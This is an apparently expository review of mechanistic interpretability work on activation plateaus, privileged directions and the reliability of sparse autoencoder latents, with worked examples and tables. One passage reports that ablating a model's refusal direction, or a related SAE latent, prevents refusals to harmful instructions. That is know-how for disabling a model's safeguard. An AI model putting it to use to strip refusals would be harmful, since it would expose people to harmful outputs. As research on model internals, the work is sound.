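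They also checked that combining two contrastive directions changes the model's text in a sensible way. With the prompt "The other day I met someone who", a 30-degree rotation toward poverty gave a continuation about a man with no money for food, and a 20-degree rotation toward the female end of the gender direction gave one about a woman's jewellery. A 30-degree rotation toward both gave one about a homeless woman sleeping on the street. The researchers note that sensible text doesn't establish that a direction is one of the model's features.

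### What the exponent p measures

To summarise a pair in one number, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response to a perturbation v has the form

R(v) = F(w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p + …)

Here vᵢ is the perturbation's component along direction i, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to that direction, and F is an unspecified function. F describes how the response grows with the size of the perturbation, including any initial plateau. The exponent p describes only how the response depends on the perturbation's direction, so a model could have plateaus at any value of p.

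The plateau breaks when the sum inside F reaches a fixed level. Rotating by an angle α moves the activation sideways by sin(α) times its length, so each component is proportional to sin(α). The two pure directions determine w₁ and w₂, which leaves

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions and α is that of the mixture. If one plots the two terms in brackets against each other, the points lie on a curve called a superellipse. It is a quarter of a circle when p is 2, and it bulges outward toward the corner of a square as p grows. The researchers chose the p that best fitted the measured points, typically about 33 per pair.

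The formula is easiest to read when both directions break the plateau at 10 degrees. For an equal mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, and for small angles the equation becomes 2·(α/(10√2))^p = 1. The mixture therefore breaks the plateau at

α ≈ 10 · 2^(1/2 − 1/p) degrees

| p | Mixture breaks at | Push along each direction, as a share of what it needs alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0° | 71% |
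| 2.21 | 10.3° | 73% |
| 2.42 | 10.6° | 75% |
| 3 | 11.2° | 79% |
| infinite | 14.1° | 100% |

An infinite p means that each direction has its own threshold, and the other direction contributes nothing to reaching it. The average p for contrastive directions is 2.42, so the effect is modest. Their mixtures need about 6 per cent more rotation than they would if the directions were not privileged, compared with 41 per cent more if the thresholds were completely independent.

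Because two directions rarely have equal sensitivity, the test should be whether their mixture breaks the plateau at a larger angle than p = 2 implies, rather than whether it needs a larger push than either direction alone. For example, if one direction breaks the plateau at 8 degrees and the other at 16, an equal mixture breaks it at about 10.1 degrees when p is 2 and at about 10.5 degrees when p is 2.42, both of which lie between the two pure angles. The formula divides by each direction's own angle to account for this difference in sensitivity.

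### Why p = 2 cannot privilege many features

When p is 2, the sum inside F is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of squares. For two equally sensitive perpendicular directions, it is v₁² + v₂², the squared length of the perturbation in their plane. Rotating the perturbation within that plane doesn't change this length, so the response can't be used to identify which two directions the formula started from.

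The same thing happens on a larger scale in superposition. Any quadratic form can be rewritten using perpendicular axes, and a space has only as many perpendicular axes as dimensions. If 10,000 equally sensitive features are spread as evenly as possible across 768 dimensions, their squared readings for a random direction of length 1 add up to 10,000/768, or about 13. The total for a feature direction is also about 13, with 1 from its own reading and about 12 from its overlaps with the other features, so the model would respond no more strongly to a feature than to noise of the same length.

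A higher exponent gives more weight to one large reading than to many small ones. With p = 3 and random feature directions, a feature's own reading still contributes 1, but the small overlaps together contribute about 0.75. The total is therefore about 1.75 for a feature direction and 0.75 for a random one, so if a feature direction breaks the plateau at 10 degrees, a random direction breaks it at about 13 degrees.

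Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that even without superposition, p = 2 can't make every feature more sensitive than every mixture. If three perpendicular features have sensitivities of 4, 4 and 1, an equal mixture of the first two scores 4, compared with 1 for the third feature. They are right, but raising p to 2.42 hardly helps, since the mixture then still scores about 3.5. The sensitivities in their data also differ widely. Feature-specific error correction therefore needs an exponent above 2, but a value only slightly above 2 doesn't guarantee that every feature is more sensitive than every mixture.

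### The measured exponents

The researchers tested three kinds of candidate feature. The first was a set of 33 contrastive directions for 10 natural languages, 9 programming languages, and 14 concepts such as age, tense and sentiment. The second was the 33 SAE latents most active on web text, taken from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents. The third was a set of vectors found with MELBO, a method that searches for the vectors that most disturb later layers.

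They also tested three kinds of baseline: isotropic random directions, averaged differences between unrelated web texts ("random-difference" in the table), and PCA directions (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most).

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
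| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

Each direction appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers therefore computed the intervals by resampling directions rather than pairs. The contrastive result is clearly above all three baselines, and the result for SAE latents is also clearly above them, but by a smaller margin. The MELBO interval only just excludes 2 and overlaps the baselines' intervals.

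The curves fit well, with a median misfit below 2 per cent for every kind of direction. For wealth and gender, p was 2.40 and the measured points lay on average 1.2 per cent from the fitted curve. Even these small misfits matter, because a curve with p = 2.42 departs from a circle by only 6 per cent at its widest point. The evidence therefore comes more from hundreds of pairs departing from a circle in the same direction than from any single pair.

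The overlap filter also removed 210 of the 528 contrastive pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say most of these are pairs of natural languages, which all subtract the same English prompts. But ten languages form only 45 pairs, so most of the removed pairs must include at least one direction that isn't a language. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically overlap by about 0.017, so contrastive directions evidently overlap a fair amount. The result covers only the 60 per cent of pairs that overlap little.

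### Variations on the experiment

The contrastive result held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The researchers also varied the experiment in several other ways:

- adding the direction instead of rotating toward it
- perturbing at layer 5, 10 or 20, or at a different token
- measuring at layer 30 or 35
- measuring cosine distance or KL divergence instead of L2 distance
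- halving or doubling the threshold
- starting from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or computer code instead of general web text

The mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63, and the median between 2.11 and 2.50. A result that depended on a single layer or distance measure would probably have failed at least one of these checks.

The Chinese Wikipedia texts help address the earlier worry about erasure because they contain little English for a contrastive direction to remove. The exponent was still above 2 on these texts, so erasure is unlikely to explain it. This doesn't settle how much of the raw sensitivity to these directions comes from erasure.

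In another check, the researchers took 40 contrastive pairs and turned each direction gradually toward a random one, refitting p along the way. The median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This smooth decline is only weak support for the method, because p has to fall at some point on almost any path from a pair with p above 2 to a random pair. A jagged curve, however, would have cast doubt on the method.

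### How informative the baselines are

Two of the three baselines should give a fitted p near 2 for almost any model. An equal mixture of two isotropic random directions is itself an isotropic random direction, so on average it breaks the plateau at the same angle as the two directions it combines. Nearly the same argument applies to random-difference directions, because a mixture of two of them is roughly an average of 60 differences instead of 30, and both averages are spread thinly over many features.

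These baselines are still useful because they show that the fitting procedure doesn't produce values above 2 by itself. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe the random-difference directions as their most stringent control, but these are much less concentrated than contrastive directions, which matters a great deal for this test. The PCA directions are more informative because a mixture of the first two is not another PCA direction, so p could have been well above 2. It wasn't, so the model evidently doesn't privilege a direction just because activations vary a lot along it.

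MELBO directions have the opposite problem, because the search selects them for their large effect. A direction at a peak of sensitivity tends to have more effect than nearby directions, and a mixture of two such directions is at neither peak. If the response were quadratic, this selection alone could not push p above 2, because each direction's own sensitivity cancels out of the formula. With any other kind of response, the search would tend to find pairs with p above 2. The MELBO result is therefore better evidence that the response isn't quadratic than that these directions are features.

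In *Finding features in transformers*, SAE latents needed about as large a perturbation as random directions did. In this test, however, the latents are privileged over their mixtures. If both results applied to the same latents, a mixture of two latents would need a larger perturbation than a random direction, which is a mixture of thousands of features. Feature-specific error correction should instead make pure features most sensitive, pairs less sensitive and random directions least sensitive.

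The two studies chose their latents differently, so their results may not conflict. The latents could also be real but unusually weak features. In either case, p tests only part of the theory, because its formula deliberately removes the model's sensitivity to each individual direction. A direction can have p above 2 and still affect the model less than noise does. Studies that use p to test the theory should also report the plateau-breaking angles, including those for random directions.

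### A denoising network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their method on a small network whose features they knew. Its task comes from Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of the theory of computation in superposition. The input is a long list of zeros with two ones, plus random noise in every entry. The network has to return the list without the noise, which amounts to rounding each entry to the nearest whole number. Its hidden layer is much narrower than the list.

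Vaintrob (2026), in *A tale of three theories*, trained such networks and found that the input weights fell into three rough clusters, around −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept this coarse pattern but did no training in the usual sense. They set every weight at random to −1, 0 or 1 and computed

y = c₂ · Eᵀ tanh³(c₁ · E x)

where x is the noisy input, E holds the random weights, and the function tanh³ acts on each hidden neuron separately. They tuned only the two scaling factors, c₁ and c₂, and the share of weights that are zero. The hidden layer had 1,024 neurons, and the list had 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 entries, each of which is one feature.

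Starting from an input with two active features, they perturbed along pairs of inactive ones. The fitted p was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest when the network had the most features per neuron. Turning the directions away from the true features brought it down steadily to 2. In the network with 8,192 features, the order was also the one that the theory predicts:

| Perturbation | Length at which the plateau breaks |
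|---|---|
| One feature | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Equal mixture of two features | 4.70 |
| Random direction | 5.93 |

So the method detects known features in a network that privileges them. The network is less convincing as a model of error correction. An active feature normally has a value of 1, but the plateau breaks only when it reaches about 4. The noise in the network's own task, spread over 8,192 entries, has a total length of about 16, and a random perturbation breaks the plateau at 5.93. By this measure, the task's ordinary noise breaks the plateau even though a feature at normal strength doesn't. This is partly because the L2 distance adds up thousands of tiny output errors, and partly because the researchers set the threshold at half of a very large maximum response. The test shows that features change the output more than noise of equal length, but it doesn't show that the edge of the plateau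 separates signal from noise.

The activation function also contributes to the result. Near zero, tanh³ grows like the cube of its input, so it suppresses small values much more than an ordinary activation function would. Vaintrob chose it because it simplifies the mathematics, and expects the main behaviour to be similar with ReLUs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't rely much on the exact exponents for this reason, and list standard activation functions and deeper networks as the next things to try.

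### Whether the true exponent is higher

The denoising network gives one reason to think that 2.42 is too low. When the researchers used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, p fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6. Contrastive directions are surely imperfect approximations of whatever features Gemma has, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard 2.42 as a probable lower bound.

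The fit itself may be a second reason. The two-term formula ignores all the other features, on the assumption that their small overlaps contribute almost nothing, and the researchers take the good fits as confirmation. But in the example with 10,000 features in 768 dimensions and p = 3, the overlaps contributed 0.75. The total would be 1.75 for a pure direction and about 1.46 for an equal mixture of the same length. The mixture would break the plateau at 10.6 degrees, and fitting the two-term formula would give a p of about 2.4 instead of 3.

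The exact curve and the fitted superellipse differ by less than 0.3 per cent at every mixing angle. This is well within the scatter of the real data, so the discrepancy would not be detectable from the fit. A measured exponent of 2.4 is therefore compatible with a true exponent of 3 and a crowded space.

The result is equally compatible with a true exponent of 2.4, perfectly aligned directions and no crowding. Correcting for misalignment requires knowing how far the contrastive directions are from the features, and correcting for crowding requires knowing how many features there are. Neither number is available for a language model. The lower-bound argument makes the small effect less damaging to the theory, but it isn't evidence for the theory.

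### Where the method and other evidence disagree

If p reliably separated features from other directions, one could find features by searching for the directions with the highest p. The search would need only ordinary text, without labels or a list of concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, which they have not published in detail. The search found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that a p above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

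A later experiment raises doubts about "necessary" too. Ferreira da Silva applied the method to directions from the J-lens, a technique that Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens uses a Jacobian to estimate how an activation in the middle of a model will affect later layers, and converts the result into scores for tokens. Each token therefore has its own direction at a given layer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the main claims in Qwen3.6-27B and judged the J-lens useful but limited.

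Ferreira da Silva tested the same model with 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words, perturbing at layer 36 of 64. Contrastive directions came out as privileged over their mixtures, but J-lens directions did not. English words were harder to test because their directions overlap so much that only one pair passed the usual filter. Ferreira da Silva didn't know why the two languages differed in this respect.

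Either the J-lens directions are not the model's features, or the method misses some features. Ferreira da Silva became less confident in both the J-lens and the method. This seems right, since there is independent evidence for the J-lens, and there has been no language model with known features to test p on.

The disagreement might also be less direct than it looks. A Jacobian describes the response to very small changes, so the J-lens may share the weakness of Mack's failed attempt to use derivatives as a shortcut. A J-lens direction could predict what the model is about to write without being a direction along which earlier noise correction preserves a signal. Both methods could then still be valid, but they would find different things, and "feature" would need a narrower definition than most researchers give it.

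### From privileged directions to superposition

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that an exponent above 2 is consistent with superposition and error correction but doesn't prove either. They also point out that their main result doesn't depend on what causes plateaus. Even if basins of attraction or a return to a curved surface caused the plateaus, the model would still respond differently to the contrastive directions than to their mixtures.

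Passing this test does not establish computation in superposition, because a model with no superposition could also pass. A quadratic response cannot privilege more directions than the space has dimensions, and the argument against p = 2 depends on this limit. But the experiment tested only 33 directions of each candidate kind in a space of 3,584 dimensions, which has room for all 33 to be perpendicular, along with thousands more.

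One such model has 3,584 perpendicular features, each with its own threshold. A perturbation along one feature breaks the plateau when it reaches that feature's threshold. An equal mixture of two features has to be 1.41 times as long to break it, so p is infinite. The thresholds aren't necessary, because a slight upward curve in the response to each feature is enough. Suppose that each feature affects its own separate part of the later activation, and that doubling a feature's reading multiplies its effect by 2.3 instead of 2. The L2 distance then gives a p of about 2.42, the average for contrastive directions.

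The measured exponents therefore support the theory's claim that later layers respond to particular directions in a way that a quadratic response to the whole activation can't explain. They provide very little evidence about whether there are more such directions than dimensions, as the theory also claims. Under superposition, an exponent above 2 is necessary for telling features from noise, but such an exponent can also occur without superposition.

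The same method could address the missing part if it covered enough directions. Gemma's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and the Gemma Scope dictionary has more than four times as many latents, but the researchers tested only the 33 most active. Testing a random sample of a few hundred would show roughly what share of the dictionary is privileged over its mixtures. If that share implied well over 3,584 distinct privileged directions, and if those directions also broke the plateau sooner than random ones did, then one perpendicular direction per feature could no longer explain the result. If only the most active latents passed, the privileged directions might well fit into the available dimensions without superposition.

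## Telling features of the model from features of the dataset

Nobody knows how many of the latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are features of the model. The autoencoder learns only from activations, so it can learn a latent for a pattern in the text even if the model doesn't use that pattern.

### Features of the activations

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an essay from Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe how activations are distributed, from "features of the model", which the model's computations use. Its argument applies to any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and the study of single neurons.

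In the simplest example, a model computes some function of two numbers, x and y. Every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the model doesn't use this relationship. The curve still appears in the activations, because they are transformations of the inputs, and an SAE will use latents to represent it. Text has far more regularities than a model of limited size can learn to use, so some of what an SAE finds in a language model must reflect regularities the model doesn't use, though the example doesn't show how much.

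Computation also leaves unused directions behind. The essay describes ten neurons that together approximate x², but three are enough to show the problem. Suppose they output ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds them up with weights 1, 2 and 2:

| x | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 9 |

The next layer uses only the direction (1, 2, 2). PCA would return roughly (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in these activations. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.81, and it is impossible to tell from the activations alone which one the next layer uses.

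The essay then gives a hypothetical example in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each. Every function occupies ten dimensions of the activation space, and later layers may read only one of them, leaving the others as by-products. If language models compute in superposition, their MLP activations could be full of these by-products. Many would look interpretable, because they vary mainly when their function is in use.

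Some readers replied that measuring effects on the output would show which directions the model doesn't use. One pointed out that in the x² example, the gradient of the output always points along the direction that the next layer reads. The essay's defenders answered that these readers were conceding the argument, which is about methods that look at activations alone. Methods that combine several layers can have the same problem. If a layer only rotates the activations, the irrelevant curve is present before and after it, and a method trained on both sets of activations will find the curve twice.

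### What the choice of text changes

An SAE can also miss a direction that the model uses. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. They trained one on the Pile, a general text collection, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each SAE explained about 81 per cent of the variance on its own kind of text and about 75 per cent on the other kind, a difference that looks modest.

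The researchers then tried to use the latents to rebuild the model's refusal direction, the contrastive direction between harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

The best chat latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Its closest counterpart in the Pile SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat latent's direction from the model was more effective at preventing refusals than removing the Pile latent's direction, and slightly more effective than removing the refusal direction.

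They also trained SAEs on the base model, Qwen before chat training. A base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this direction, the SAE's training text mattered more than the version of the model.

The likely reason is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so an SAE with a limited number of latents gains little by using one for them. A much larger dictionary might include one. The study covers one small model, with one SAE per combination of text and model, so chance in training could explain some of the difference, but a gap of 32 latents to one is hard to explain by chance alone. The absence of a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

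### Interpretable latents from random weights

It is also easy to make the opposite error and find latents where the model has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one with its weights from before training, one with newly drawn weights of the same typical size, and one with newly drawn weights but the trained token vectors.

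A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE. It then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in new passages activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

The scores fell almost to chance only in a fourth comparison, in which the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This shows that the interpretable latents in a random network come from each token having a fixed starting vector. The word "table" starts from the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. Multiplying by a random matrix W preserves this structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, then Wh is a sparse sum of the directions Ww₁, Ww₂ and so on, with the same coefficients.

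Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly kept responding to one or a few. The researchers argue that a high average interpretability score can't establish that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

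*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) puts the randomness in the SAE instead of the model. In the least restrictive version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs were nearly as interpretable as ordinary ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. They also did as well in a causal test, which checks whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris.

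These directions are less random than the comparison suggests. A limit of 0.8 allows a latent to turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a true feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Fixing the directions completely lowered the causal score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But in one comparison, the best single latent still identified a concept with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as for the ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

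Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. With realistic differences in how often features were active, the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. This fits the explanation for the missing refusal latent. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial activations are unusually crowded. With 20 active features, a typical false reading is about 0.45 in 100 dimensions and 0.16 in 768.

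### The same text, different latents

An SAE's latents depend on its random starting weights, even when the model and the training text are fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. They paired latents from different SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents, and about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30 per cent.

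Many of the unshared latents had good explanations, so an interpretable latent isn't necessarily reproducible. The overlap was larger with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of SAE that penalises the size of the coefficients. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the model's features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75 per cent. This is higher than the rate in Pythia, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

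Unstable latents are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. To see how this can happen, suppose activations fill a plane evenly and an SAE represents it with three directions 120 degrees apart. Another run could learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. No cosine similarity between the two sets would exceed 0.5, so no direction would count as shared, even though both sets represent the same plane.

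Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled latents from many runs and built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. They also describe other recent attempts to make SAEs more stable, including training them on text the model generated.

Better reproducibility solves only part of the problem because all 96 SAEs used the same data, so a pattern that exists only in the text would also reappear across them. The damage to GPT-2's predictions is better evidence that the stable latents, as a group, carry information the model needs, but it doesn't show that the model uses each of their directions separately.

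### What the model's response adds

A perturbation experiment tests whether later layers use a direction. In the three-neuron example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the activations leaves the output unchanged, because 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0. Adding (1, 2, 2) raises it by 9. The test needs no information about how the activations are distributed. A direction that no later layer reads will fail the test even if it is prominent in the data.

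Random networks are less of a problem for this kind of perturbation test than for interpretability scores. Untrained OLMo models responded almost in proportion to the perturbation, without the plateaus seen in trained models. If an untrained model's response is close to linear, the squared L2 distance is a quadratic form and the exponent p should be 2 for every pair of directions, including contrastive ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six trained models but no untrained one, so this easily tested prediction is still unchecked.

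*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing a model's activations along some direction can have the intended effect for a misleading reason. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for English and −1 for Mandarin, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is 0 on all real text, but later layers would react if it changed. Moving an English activation along the direction (1, 1) until its projection matches that of a Mandarin activation turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The output changes as if the model had read the language from this direction, but only because the second entry now has a value that never occurs on real text.

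Contrastive directions partly avoid this error because they can't contain an entry that never varies in real text. MELBO vectors can contain one, because the search selects whatever disturbs later layers most. This could also explain why searching for a high p found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. A feature has to be both present in real activations and used by later layers, so identifying one takes evidence from both the text and the model's response.

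A successful intervention also doesn't identify one exact direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that geometrically distinct refusal-related directions all make a model refuse more often, in much the same way, and differ mainly in the style of the refusal. Any direction that overlaps with a direction the model uses will have some effect if the intervention is large enough, which is a reason to measure how large it has to be.

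### The text that remains in the test

Perturbation tests therefore depend less on data than SAEs do, but they still rely on text in three places. The candidate directions come from contrastive prompts or from an SAE's training data. The starting activations come from passages of text. The better baselines match the covariance of real activations, which Lee and Heimersheim showed is necessary.

The random-difference control shows that neither the averaging nor the covariance of real activations is enough to raise the exponent. It can't show that the model responds to the intended concept, because a contrastive direction contains every difference that is consistent across its pairs. English and Mandarin prompts, for example, differ in script and tokenization as well as language.

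A stricter control would keep a consistent difference between the two sets of passages but remove the concept. For example, the difference between the average activations of 30 passages that end in "table" and 30 that end in "seven" could serve as a candidate direction. If such directions also had an exponent of 2.4, a high exponent would not require anything as abstract as wealth or gender. This seems quite possible at layer 2, where activations probably still represent mainly their own token.

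The exponent stayed above 2 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the source of the starting texts, so the result is unlikely to depend on one kind of text. But they used the same contrastive directions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that different prompts for the same concept would give the same direction.

Building the direction a second time from new prompts would test this. Suppose that the difference within each pair has a part shared by all pairs and a part specific to that pair, and that the specific part is three times as long. Averaging 30 pairs shrinks the specific part to 3/√30, or 0.55 times the shared part, so the result has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the shared direction. Two independent sets of prompts would then give directions with a similarity of about 0.88², or 0.77. The square root of the measured similarity therefore estimates how well each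 direction matches what the two sets have in common. A flaw that both sets share, such as the difference in script, would not lower the similarity, so this test would miss it.

### Activations built from latents

If SAE latents were the model's features, one might expect to be able to assemble a convincing activation from them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tests this with three recipes. Each starts from a real activation, takes the coefficients of its active latents, and gives them to other latents:

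- The "random" recipe chooses the new latents at random.
- The "baseline" recipe replaces each latent with one of the ten that are active about equally often.
- The "structured" recipe also copies some geometry. It chooses a new top latent that is active about as often as the strongest original one and has a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with it, the average similarity between two real activations. It then chooses the others so that their similarities to the new top latent match those in the original.

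The researchers moved real activations at layer 1 toward each kind of target in steps of length 0.5, and recorded the step at which the L2 distance at the end of the model rose most steeply. They also repeated the experiment with steps of 1 per cent of the distance to the target:

| Target | Steepest rise, fixed steps | Steepest rise, share of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 52% |
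| Structured latents | 43.5 | 56% |
| Baseline latents | 49.6 | 57% |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 55% |
| Random vector with matched covariance | 52.5 | 65% |

With fixed steps, the structured recipe comes closest to real activations. The paper concludes that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", because the relations between the latents matter.

The last column weakens this conclusion. Most of the structured recipe's advantage disappears once the effect of distance to the target is removed. The recipe requires the target's top latent to resemble the original's, so its targets lie closer to the starting point and the model reaches the boundary sooner. The paper says that random latents still do worse than the other two recipes in this version, but in its figures the distribution for random latents is the closest of the three to that for real activations. All three recipes still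 behave more like real activations than random vectors do.

The synthetic activations also had weaker plateaus than real ones. The regions around structured activations were about as flat as those around random vectors, and the regions around baseline activations were the least flat.

The SAE's reconstruction error accounted for very little of this difference. The latents can therefore reproduce a real activation well enough in the right combination, and the problem is probably the new combinations. This is weak support for the individual latents, because any dictionary that reconstructs an activation accurately will produce something close to the original. The recipes also don't account for which latents tend to be active together, and the test covers one layer of one small model.

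### Two verdicts on SAE latents

SAE latents broke Gemma's plateaus no sooner than random directions did in the May 2026 study, yet they had an exponent above 2 in the June one. Both results can hold for the same latents, because the exponent doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to each direction. Suppose two latents each break the plateau at 30 degrees, their equal mixture breaks it at 31.4 degrees, and a random direction breaks it at 28 degrees. The model is then no more sensitive to the latents than to the random direction, but the latents' exponent is still 2.28. The exponent would be the same if the angles for the latents and their mixture were all smaller by the same factor.

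The studies also chose latents differently. The May study used the most active latents on each test prompt, and got similar results with latents drawn at random. The June study used the most active latents across 10,000 short web texts. In both Pythia and GPT-2, common latents are more likely to reappear when the SAE is retrained, so the June selection probably included fewer latents that depend on the starting seed than a random sample would. Nobody can check for seed dependence within the Gemma Scope collection because, as DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose, all its SAEs started from the same seed.

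Common latents also have a disadvantage, because many may already be active in the starting texts, while the theory's prediction is about adding an absent feature. Lee and Heimersheim avoided this problem in GPT-2 by using inactive latents.

The most plausible reading is that some latents lie near directions that the model treats separately, but that the model responds weakly to many of them. Measuring both quantities on the same inactive latents would test this:

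| Breaks the plateau before a matched baseline | Exponent above 2 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model privileges this direction, as it should a feature |
| No | Yes | The direction is distinct from its mixtures, but the model responds weakly to it |
| Yes | No | The model is sensitive to this region of the space, but not to this direction in particular |
| No | No | The direction may only describe the text |

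The third row would also give evidence about unstable latents. If different SAEs divide the same plane in different ways and no division is privileged in the model, every pair of directions in that plane should have an exponent near 2.

### Checks for a claimed feature

No single experiment distinguishes the model's features from patterns in the text, but each of the following checks rules out a different explanation. Suppose someone claims that a direction in a model represents "Mandarin".

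1. Find the direction again from different text, using new prompts for a contrastive direction or another corpus for an SAE. This rules out an accident of one dataset. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, applied a related test to latents for whether a question is answerable, using several datasets.
2. For an SAE latent, train the SAE again with another seed. This rules out an accident of one training run. If the latent disappears, check whether the new latents cover the same subspace.
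3. Run the whole procedure on the same architecture with random weights. Whatever survives can come from the text and the architecture without any learning. This applies to the perturbation measurements as well as to the search for the direction.
4. Perturb activations from texts without Mandarin, and compare the plateau-breaking angle with that of baselines that have similar covariance and are equally concentrated in a few features. This rules out a direction that seems sensitive only because the baseline is weak. Using "Mandarin minus French" on English texts would also rule out the loss of English as the cause.
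5. Measure the exponent for mixtures with other candidate directions. A value near 2 would suggest that the model responds to the region and not to the particular direction.
6. Compare the size of the perturbation with how far real Mandarin text moves activations along the same direction. This guards against effects that appear only at strengths the model never meets, as in the denoising network.
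7. Remove the direction while the model processes real Mandarin text, and see whether its handling of Mandarin gets worse while other abilities stay intact. This rules out a direction that can influence the model but plays no part in its normal work. A null result is less conclusive, because the model may recover the information from other tokens.
8. Find the neurons or attention layers that read the direction, and check that disabling them removes its effect. This is the most laborious check, but it replaces a correlation between a push and a response with an account of how the model uses the feature.

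The first three require no theory of superposition and would eliminate many weak candidates. English-to-Mandarin directions have done well on parts of the fourth and fifth. The random-weight comparison would be a sensible next experiment, since it requires only the existing prompts and a model with randomly redrawn weights.
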